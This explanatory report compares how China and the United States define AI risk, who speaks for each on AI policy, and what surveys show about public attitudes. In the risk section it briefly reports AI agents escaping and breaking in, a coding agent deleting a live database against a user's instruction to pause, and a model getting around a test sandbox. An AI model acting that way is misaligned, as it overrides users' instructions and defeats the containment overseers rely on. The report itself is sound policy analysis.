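# How China and the United States See AI Risk, and Whether They Can Cooperate on AI Safety

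## What do China and the United States mean by AI risk, and who speaks for each?

China and the United States build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence systems, and both governments see AI as central to their rivalry. Scientists, officials and company heads in both countries also warn that AI could do serious harm, some of it across borders. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that this dialogue can reduce the danger if its goals stay modest. Its success depends partly on whether the two sides mean the same thing by "risk". Much of the time they do, but there are important exceptions.

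### The kinds of risk

The discussion centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the frontier moves as models improve. A mainly Beijing-based group wrote the paper with Chinese and foreign contributors. It also treats agents as frontier AI. These are systems that developers build on such models to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

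Some developers keep these models on their own servers, where they can watch how people use them and cut off a customer. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. Chinese developers have increasingly chosen open weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, used a Chinese one to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more restricted American models had proved less helpful.

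Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Since April 2025, for example, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers clone the voices of senior US officials to get into accounts or obtain sensitive information or money. Governments worry most about misuse involving cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons.

AI can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to pause changes to the code, a case that the World Internet Conference also cites. People could still intervene afterwards, and the platform added safeguards. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Smaller incidents offer hints of how this might begin. Researchers said that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the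 sandbox, or sealed test environment, in which Britain's AI Security Institute was examining it.

Job loss has already reached the courts. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes a Chinese ruling that a company broke the law when it fired a man on the grounds that AI had taken his job. Military risk covers AI in weapons and command. For example, if targeting software mistook a civilian ship for a warship, a commander who trusted it could start a crisis that neither government wanted. Civilian discussions often leave this out. The World Internet Conference calls military AI an important part of the subject but sets it aside.

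Content risk, the category least familiar to American readers, means in Chinese policy the danger that AI spreads information the authorities consider false, harmful or politically destabilising. Some of this would worry officials anywhere, such as the deepfake video that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which a candidate appeared to withdraw. But the Chinese category also covers ordinary questions about politics and culture. For China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a researcher asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave a stock answer about the government's work for ethnic minorities and named no programme. In sample test questions that accompany a Chinese safety standard, such preservation efforts come under "undermining national unity".

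### Two meanings of "AI safety"

English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidental failures, such as those in aircraft, and "security" for protection against attackers. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) explains that, depending on context, AI *anquan* in Chinese policy can refer to extreme dangers from powerful models, the protection of a model against hackers, or the control of politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security" instead of choosing one.

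The political sense has legal force. Standards that China issued in March 2025, effective that November, require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 listed risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official code of political and social norms. Companies cannot legally launch a model in China until they have filed it with the internet regulator and passed these tests. Wang concludes that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by AI safety.

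Observers disagree about how far the Chinese meaning of AI risk also covers the dangers that American researchers have in mind. The China Media Project thinks Western observers, including Sheehan, have been too quick to see convergence. Sheehan bases his view on where the Party's leaders placed their July 2024 call for a system to oversee AI safety. They put it beside food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He infers that they had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones.

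These readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is based on what regulators enforce and the other on what leaders say they intend. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, themselves hold that control over sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, while weapons and loss of control appear in non-binding guidance. That division has begun to blur. A May 2026 policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and officials have started drafting a mandatory national standard for agents. A Chinese official who speaks of AI safety may therefore mean much the same thing as an American researcher, but readers need to check the context each time.

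TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the fullest Chinese list of dangers, sorted into inherent, application and secondary risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples from earlier versions, which used the same scheme: biased training data is an inherent risk, a deepfake scam is an application risk, and job displacement is a secondary risk to society. These categories don't match those in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which are mainly malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but a Chinese law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

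Some entries on the Chinese list of AI risks have no American counterpart. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the list includes threats to ideological security and treats supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent AI risk. By that definition, US chip policy is one of the dangers. Congress is instead debating measures that depend on how powerful a model is, such as outside audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

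Americans also disagree among themselves about what AI risk means. Some care most about whether frontier AI could end human life, and others regard that question as a distraction from harms that people suffer now. Wang lists campaigns over surveillance, discrimination, the water and power that data centres consume, and chatbots that form manipulative relationships with children. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". That seems a fair description of the experts, but it fits the two governments less well, because they disagree in substance about content risk and export controls.

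### Who speaks for China

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, headed by General Secretary Xi Jinping, sets the purpose of AI development in China and the limits of permitted debate. Ministries, companies and local governments work within them.

- **The Cyberspace Administration of China** is the main internet regulator and the most powerful one for AI. It receives the filings that companies must make before launch.
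- **The National Development and Reform Commission** is the state's economic planner. It issued the May 2026 policy on agents jointly with the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, so an agency whose main business is growth helped to write the safety rules.
- **The Foreign Ministry** presents China's position abroad. In September 2026 its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to play the main role in governing it, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.
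- **The standards bodies** turn general aims into technical requirements. The most important for AI safety is TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards. It works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance and draws on research institutes, universities and companies.
- **The China AI Safety and Development Association** dates from February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It does not itself test models, although some of its member institutions do, and its exact relationship to the state is unclear.

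Chinese companies say little in public about how the state should govern AI. Wang attributes this to their founders having watched the authorities punish executives who seemed too independent. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that academics have more of a voice because they fill the government's advisory bodies. He also observed several parts of the state competing to lead on AI governance, so the single position foreigners hear may follow much argument within China.

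### Who speaks for the United States

American authority is more scattered, and no single office controls AI policy.

- **The White House** sets the administration's line. Donald Trump personally directed the dialogue with China, according to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).
- **The Treasury** has led the talks themselves. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 and proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents grave enough to threaten national security, as Fakti.bg's *Besant proposes new mechanism for artificial intelligence between the US and China* relates from Reuters.
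- **The Commerce Department** administers export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking.
- **Congress** can pass laws that bind companies and presidents, and its members press their own demands. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has asked for a US-Chinese agreement that would ban self-improving AI and guard against its use for biological or nuclear weapons.
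- **The states** legislate for themselves, California above all, where federal law is silent.
- **The AI companies** build the frontier models, write their own safety policies and lobby openly. Anthropic has even advocated independent monitors inside AI developers.

Wang expects this difference to shape any negotiation, because American officials would be under pressure from a public dispute, while Chinese officials would arrive with a more unified position.

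In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, government representatives speak for each country. China's Commerce Ministry said the first official talks on AI under the present dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials who cannot bind their governments. At one such meeting in Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists recommended red lines that frontier AI development should not cross. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed the recommendations, but neither government took on any obligation.

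### Three questions that need separate answers

Debate about the two countries tends to conflate what their people fear, what their governments fear, and what the two governments can agree on. Evidence on one of these is less useful for judging the others than one might expect.

In the United States, public fears about AI reach policymakers through elections, lawsuits, campaign groups and state legislatures, often in conflicting forms. In China, Wang argues, the authorities have dismantled most of the independent organisations that could convey such fears, and censors delete some of the remaining criticism. People there still complain online about scams and lost jobs. Wang therefore warns American negotiators not to assume that Beijing's stated priorities cover the full range of Chinese concerns. There is also little reason to expect Chinese citizens to share the government's concern about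 content risk, which is largely a fear about what they might read or say.

A shared fear does not lead the two governments to an agreement either, because each may suspect that the other would cheat or use a pause to catch up. Even exchanging safety methods is risky, because in some areas learning to test for a dangerous ability comes close to learning how to build it. Sheehan, writing in 2026, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably not achievable for now. He expects each country to reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and wants talks to help both do it better.

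China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 is weak evidence that it fears frontier AI risks. The declaration, which the United States and others also signed, placed no new requirements on anyone, and Chinese officials had long worried about being shut out of international rule-making. Sheehan also warns against loosening chip controls in exchange for more safety work from Beijing, because Beijing would be half-hearted about a promise it made to get chips.

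Governments can also cooperate when they share an interest in one narrow outcome, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because an accident in a Soviet silo would have endangered Americans too. Sheehan noted in 2024 that no equivalent technology yet existed for AI.

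## What do surveys say about Chinese and American attitudes to AI?

People in China are far more favourable to AI than people in the United States. Three separate research teams have found this since late 2024, and many of the gaps exceed 30 percentage points, far more than sampling error could explain. The evidence on fear of severe harm is weaker for China. Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI threatens humanity, while much of the Chinese evidence comes from 1,028 students at two elite universities in 2024.

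### Excitement and nervousness

Ipsos (2026), a Paris-based polling company, ran the most recent of the three surveys, questioning 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026 for its annual AI Monitor. In China, 85% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. In answer to separate questions, 83% of Chinese respondents said such products made them excited and 40% said they made them nervous. Among Americans, 33% were excited and 64% were nervous.

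The two Chinese figures add up to 123%, so at least 23% of respondents there must have said they were both excited and nervous about AI. The phrase "products and services" will make most people think of chatbots and phone apps, and someone who likes a translation app may have no opinion on whether a future system could escape human control. The answers are therefore good evidence of attitudes to AI in daily life, but rather weak evidence of attitudes to the dangers of frontier AI.

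Ipsos found that 79% of people in China say they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in the Asia-Pacific countries it surveyed. The figure was 52% in Australia, where people are much gloomier about AI. Only people who use AI can agree with this statement, so the high Chinese figure may reflect how many people there use AI as much as how many doubt it. That may be why it looks odd beside the other Chinese results.

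Chinese and American expectations for the economy differ just as sharply. In China, 77% expect greater use of AI to improve the economy. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that Americans were the most likely of all 32 publics to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Most Americans called AI's current effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Among American workers, 49% say AI has saved them time at work, compared with 62% across the 32 countries.

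Ipsos attributes American pessimism to a wider distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy favours the rich and powerful. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

The country comparisons in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation by a Stanford University institute, reuse earlier Ipsos data and the University of Melbourne study described below, so they do not count as further confirmation. The report also gives a nine-point rise between 2022 and 2025 in the share of Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks. This is weak evidence of a trend because China is missing from some of Ipsos's earlier waves, and the 2025 Chinese data, which Ipsos supplied to Stanford, may not appear in Ipsos's own published reports.

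### Trust and everyday use

The largest of the three surveys is reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, with just over a thousand in each, who answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study in partnership with the accounting firm KPMG, which helped pay for it. In China, 89% of respondents said they deliberately used AI at least every few months, compared with 53% in the United States.

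In their summary for China, the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) reported that 68% of respondents were willing to trust AI. The average was 57% across emerging economies, where the study places China, and 39% across advanced economies, which include the United States. The survey measured trust by asking whether people would rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. Each respondent answered about one of four randomly assigned subjects: generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

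Two-thirds (67%) of the Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, 51% had experienced or observed some, and 62% reported inaccurate results. Yet only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The same public can therefore look anxious or contented, depending on whether a pollster asks about concern or about the balance of risks and benefits.

Edelman's *Flash Poll* (2025) found an even wider gap in trust, with 87% of Chinese respondents trusting AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries from 17 to 27 October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. Fewer than 100 Chinese respondents distrusted AI, too few for Edelman to analyse as a group.

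Chinese trust in AI was 68% in one survey and 87% in another. The surveys took place about a year apart, but differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. People can more easily say that they trust AI as a technology than that they would rely on its advice about a diagnosis or a job applicant. Percentages from different surveys are therefore a poor basis for comparing countries, even when both surveys use the word "trust".

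Edelman also reported that 54% of Chinese respondents "embrace" the growing use of AI and 10% "reject" it, compared with 17% and 49% of Americans. Respondents chose among five words: resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic and passionate. Edelman counted the last two as embracing AI and the first two as rejecting it, so the 49% of Americans who "reject" AI include people who were only hesitant about it. The gap between the two countries is still large. About a third of Chinese respondents fell between the two labels, so trust in AI is much more common in China than enthusiasm for it.

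Trust in AI varies little with age in China, where Edelman found that 88% of people aged 18 to 34 and 86% of those over 55 trusted it. In the United States, the figures were 40% and 23%. The youngest Americans were less than half as likely to trust AI as the oldest Chinese group.

Some of Edelman's questions concerned who gains from AI. Respondents had to choose which of two opposite outcomes was more likely, with no middle option:

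- 54% of Americans and 26% of Chinese respondents expected people like themselves to be left behind by generative AI.
- 71% in China and 40% in the United States expected it to improve most people's working lives.
- 73% in China and 33% in the United States expected it to lift people out of poverty and not push more into it.
- 70% of Americans expected business leaders to be dishonest with employees about job cuts due to AI, and so did 39% of Chinese respondents.

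Income was linked to people's expectations in both countries. In China, 36% of the poorest quarter of respondents expected to be left behind, compared with 21% of the richest quarter. But even among the richest Americans, 47% expected to be left behind, a higher share than among the poorest Chinese. Personal income therefore cannot explain most of the difference between the countries, though expectations about future income might.

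### Regulation and trust in government

Surveys offer only indirect support for the idea that Chinese respondents are relaxed about AI because they trust their government to control it. In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, but the results do not include China. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans did, the lowest share in 30 countries. The average was 54%, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, and Singapore had the highest share, at 81%. Edelman also left out China when it asked whether people trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about generative AI. About a quarter of Americans did.

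Edelman asked people in China and the United States whether they were comfortable with their employer, business, the media and government using AI. At least 66% of Chinese respondents were comfortable with each of the four, compared with less than half of American respondents. These results fit the guess about trust in government, but Chinese respondents may equally like AI regardless of who uses it.

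In the Melbourne study, 69% of Chinese respondents said current safeguards were sufficient, while only 43% of respondents across all 47 countries considered current laws adequate. Chinese respondents were also slightly less likely than average to say that AI needs regulation (63% against 70%). Only 49% of them were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% of the Chinese sample called the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any AI rules. Their answers presumably reflected general confidence rather than a judgement of the rules.

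In the United States, estimates of trust in regulation depend heavily on the wording. In a 25-country survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 44% of American respondents trusted the United States to regulate AI "effectively" and 47% did not. Ipsos found only 31% trust in the same year with the word "responsibly". Neither result suggests that Americans want less regulation. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, which Stanford HAI also reproduces, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

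### American views of severe risk

Majorities of Americans are worried about the pace of AI development and the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026. It found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A month earlier, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data, a research site, compared five American surveys in November 2026 and found more people negative than positive about AI in every one.

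The 73% includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, and people can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely, so the figure does not show that most Americans expect AI to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17% of Americans said AI was very likely to cause human extinction and 27% said it was somewhat likely, 44% in all. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities repeated the question with time limits such as 10 or 50 years, it got lower estimates.

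American AI experts are much more optimistic than the American public, at least about everyday effects. In Pew surveys from 2024, 73% of AI experts living in the United States expected AI to improve how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of US adults. That 50-point gap is as wide as most of the gaps between Americans and Chinese.

The Chinese results from Ipsos, Edelman and the Melbourne team described here cover trust, excitement, work and everyday harms. None is comparable to Quinnipiac's 73%, so it is unclear how a representative Chinese sample would answer the same question. In a somewhat more comparable earlier poll, the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group run by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked Chinese respondents about "pausing giant AI experiments", the proposal in a widely publicised open letter of March 2023. It found that 27.4% supported a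 pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and a further 5.65% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. Far more, 90.81%, wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large model used in social services. But support for a pause is at best a rough measure of fear of extinction, and it is unclear how well the sample represented the country.

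### The 2024 survey of elite Chinese students

The most detailed Chinese answers on severe AI risk come from a narrow group, students at the country's two most prestigious universities. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential positions. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) covered 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. The survey ran from 18 to 20 April 2024 on online forums open only to current students, and respondents received 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). They answered more than two years before the 2026 incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments.

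About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed. Men were a little more positive than women (82.9% to 75.8%). Corvino and Li point out that the result resembles one from an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, in which 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. The Ipsos survey came out ten months before ChatGPT, so experience with modern chatbots cannot have created the gap between the two countries.

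Among the students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. American polls the previous year had found much more support, with 58% to 61% in favour in YouGov's, depending on the framing, and 51% in one by Rethink Priorities. The American polls were taken soon after the open letter, when the idea was in the news, which may have widened the gap. Still, more than a third of these students at China's top universities supported a pause, a substantial minority in a country where AI is a national priority.

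Support for regulation was the clearest result. Of the students surveyed, 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreed. American support in comparable polls ranged from 55% to 82%, with the lowest figure coming from a question about a new federal agency modelled on the one that approves medicines. Corvino and Li expected people who were optimistic about AI to want less regulation, as they do in other countries, and were struck that these students wanted both AI and rules for it. Support for regulation also matches government policy, which is one reason to treat the result with caution.

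The students' worries form a more complicated picture:

- Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed.
- When ranking the likely causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last in a nearly identical question from Rethink Priorities.
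- When choosing the most worrying risk from AI itself, 26.6% put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, received the next-highest number of first choices. When Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, misinformation moved into second place and existential risk came third.
- Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third did not.

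The students could consistently rank AI low among causes of extinction and extinction high among AI risks. A student may think nuclear war is much more likely to end humanity and still regard extinction as one of the worst things AI could cause. It is more surprising that surveillance ranked first, since the Chinese state itself uses AI heavily for surveillance. On this subject, at least, the students were willing to name a concern that could reflect badly on the government.

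The usual pattern reverses on one question that had the same wording in both surveys, where Chinese respondents appear more worried than Americans. Corvino and Li copied the question from Rethink Priorities, which asked how much people worry in their daily lives about the effects AI could have on them. In the American survey, 72% worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the Chinese students. Another 31% of the students were worried, and 20% were neutral or unsure. Part of the difference may come from how the two surveys handled neutral answers, and American opinion may have changed in the year between them.

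Corvino and Li also asked the students whether they agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Some 60.7% disagreed, 25.7% agreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li conclude that most students think safe AI requires cooperation. That is the most natural reading, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries did would also have disagreed. The 60.7% should therefore count as an upper estimate of the share who think cooperation is necessary. It also gives little indication of what kind of cooperation the students had in mind.

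Corvino and Li warn against extending their results to the Chinese population. Although the survey was described as anonymous, students had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid, which could have discouraged frank answers on political questions.

### Which gaps rest on the same question?

Many popular comparisons between the two countries combine surveys that differ in wording, population or date. The table separates gaps measured by the same question in the same survey from other gaps.

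| Measure | China | United States | Source | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | Ipsos, 2026 | Yes |
| AI products make me excited | 83% | 33% | Ipsos, 2026 | Yes |
| AI products make me nervous | 40% | 64% | Ipsos, 2026 | Yes |
| Trust AI | 87% | 32% | Edelman, 2025 | Yes |
| Enthusiastic or passionate about growing use of AI | 54% | 17% | Edelman, 2025 | Yes |
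| Expect people like me to be left behind | 26% | 54% | Edelman, 2025 | Yes |
| Use AI at least every few months | 89% | 53% | Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Yes |
| Willing to trust an AI system | 68% | 39% (average of advanced economies) | University of Melbourne and KPMG; Gillespie and colleagues | Yes, but the second figure is not for the US alone |
| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% of elite students | 72% | Corvino and Li, 2024; Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Same wording, different populations and years |
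| Support a six-month pause | 35% of elite students | 51–61% | Corvino and Li, 2024; US polls, 2023 | Similar wording, different populations and years |
| Want government to regulate AI | 85% of elite students | 55–82% | Corvino and Li, 2024; US polls, 2022–23 | No |
| AI could threaten or end humanity | 17% of elite students agree | 44% call it likely | Corvino and Li, 2024; YouGov, 2023 | No |
| Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly | No figure | 31% | Stanford HAI, from Ipsos, 2025 | China absent from results |
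| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | No figure | 73% | Quinnipiac, 2026 | Put to Americans only |

The gaps in the upper part of the table are too large for most technical problems with the surveys to explain. Edelman's margin of error, for example, is about three points in each country, while its gap in trust is 55 points. Translation may have some effect, since "trust" or "nervous" may be a stronger word in one language than in the other. To catch such differences, the Melbourne team had one translator put its questions into each language and another translate them back into English. Translation seems unlikely to account for gaps this large across so many different questions.

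Internet samples are a more serious concern. Edelman notes that where fewer people are online, such samples tend to be younger, more urban and richer than the population, and these groups usually like AI more. The problem is probably modest for China, where 92% of people use the internet, compared with 93% of Americans. But not everyone online joins a survey panel, and rural Chinese people may still be underrepresented. Stanford HAI reports that the country differences in the Melbourne study remain after the researchers allow for age and education.

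Part of the gap between Chinese and American attitudes reflects a wider one between emerging and rich economies. Ipsos found that 76% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais were excited about AI, not far below the Chinese figure, while Canadians, Australians and Britons were nervous, much like Americans. In Edelman's survey, 67% of Brazilians trusted AI, a share between those of the Chinese and the Americans. Perhaps people who have seen technology and living standards rise together expect AI to continue the pattern.

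Wealth cannot be the whole explanation. South Korea is rich, but 74% of South Koreans surveyed by Ipsos said they were excited about AI. Even so, only 14% expected AI to improve the job market, and 55% expected AI to worsen it.

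## Does China's high approval of AI mean that people there are not worried?

No, many people in China like AI but also worry about it, above all because of work. In September 2025 the Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that nearly 80% feared AI would make their professional skills less valuable, and that the youngest were the most anxious about their occupations. *Survey reveals job concerns in time of AI* (Zhou, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that about 80% of better-off parents were concerned about AI's effect on their children's employment, though only about a quarter had done anything concrete about it.

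These figures are consistent with China's high approval of AI, but they give reason to check whether the gap with the United States is as large as it looks. The survey samples may be unrepresentative, people in the two countries may tend to answer survey questions differently, the questions may cover the wrong things, or respondents may not answer honestly.

### Online panels

Internet panels in China over-represent young and educated people. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) found that 89% of Chinese online adults had used AI tools in the past year. Like the Melbourne study, it left out people who are offline.

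Even if the Ipsos sample represented only half of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other half thought AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, the Chinese figure would fall from 85% to about 43%, which is still above the American 38%.

The people whom online panels miss may be no more worried than the people they reach. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% of American workers. Current AI tools mostly threaten desk work, though driverless cars threaten taxi drivers. Online panels also over-represent young graduates, who have some of the strongest reasons to worry.

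### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Instrument Bias*, a teaching text from Maricopa Community Colleges, describes it as more common in collectivist cultures, and researchers usually count China as one. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements, so acquiescence could inflate its results for China.

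However, acquiescence would also inflate the share of people who say AI makes them nervous, and that share is lower in China than in the United States. The "excited" and "nervous" answers add up to 123% in China and 97% in the United States. If acquiescence caused the whole difference and affected both answers equally, the corrected Chinese figures would be 70% excited and 27% nervous. The gap between the two countries would then shrink from 50 points to 37 for excitement and grow from 24 points to 37 for nervousness.

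The 2008 article *Cultural Differences* discusses another habit among Asian respondents, which is avoiding the ends of a rating scale. This matters when a pollster counts only the strongest answer. But Research Live's *Lost in translation?* reports that Japanese respondents choose extreme answers unusually rarely and that Chinese respondents differ from them significantly, so a habit found in Japan may not hold in China.

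### Questions about danger

Chinese and American respondents also differ when pollsters ask about AI's dangers without mentioning products. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 13% in China and 40% in the United States rated "the dangers of artificial intelligence" a "very serious" global problem. The survey averaged under 1,000 people per market, so the Gen Z groups were probably small, but a 27-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

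The 2019 World Risk Poll, an older survey, had similar results. It asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. Only 9% in China said it would mostly do harm, compared with 47% in North America, according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*.

Neither question mentions catastrophe. A respondent might call the dangers serious while thinking of scams, or dismiss them without having considered the possibility of losing control of AI. The 2024 survey of elite students remains the closest thing to a direct measure of Chinese views on that subject.

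### Do people hide their views?

Preference falsification means giving an answer in public or in a survey that differs from one's private view, usually out of fear or social pressure. Researchers can estimate how common it is with a list experiment.

Suppose a team wants to know how many people think their government is developing AI recklessly. It randomly splits 2,000 people into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The second group does the same with those three statements plus a fourth about reckless AI development. If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 1.7, the extra statement accounts for the difference, so about 30% of people agree with it. If only 10% admit this when asked directly, about 20% are hiding their view.

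Respondents don't reveal which statements they agree with unless they agree with all four or none. The method is less precise than a direct question because chance differences in answers to the harmless statements affect the result. In this example, the 30% could easily be off by eight points in either direction.

*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports a list experiment with 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018. The basic list asked about trust in neighbours, colleagues, drug users and the police. When asked directly, 90.4% of respondents said they trusted the central government, but the list experiment put the figure at 76.7%. The difference was only 5.3 points for local government, but 22.6 points for the then-recent removal of the limit on presidential terms, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office.

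Other teams' estimates of the overstatement range from 4 points, in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13, to 28 points, in an online study. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, emphasises how much support remains after such corrections. He cites Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), whose list experiments put support for Xi at 65–70%, compared with about 94% when people were asked directly. Hickel is right that a majority remains, but roughly a quarter of respondents seem to have claimed a loyalty they did not express when they could answer more privately. Some may have distrusted even the list, so real support could be lower.

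None of these experiments concerned AI, and the size of the overstatement depends on the subject. Criticising police use of facial recognition is much closer to a test of loyalty than praising a translation app. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Xi himself has warned that AI must not "spiral out of control", so worry about losing control of AI is probably fairly safe to admit.

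Unrepresentative samples and dishonest answers could also reinforce each other. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in government, while those with low incomes did not. An online panel with too many well-off people would therefore overrepresent those most likely to exaggerate.

### The "last bus"

Even honest answers can mislead if enthusiasm and fear lead people to give the same answer. Zilan Qian made this argument in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, starting with the layoffs of the 1990s. As China exposed its state enterprises to the market, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Their employers had also provided housing, medical care and pensions, so they lost more than their wages.

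Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. As some people got rich and others got poorer, many concluded that those who failed had themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush at each new opportunity because they fear there won't be another.

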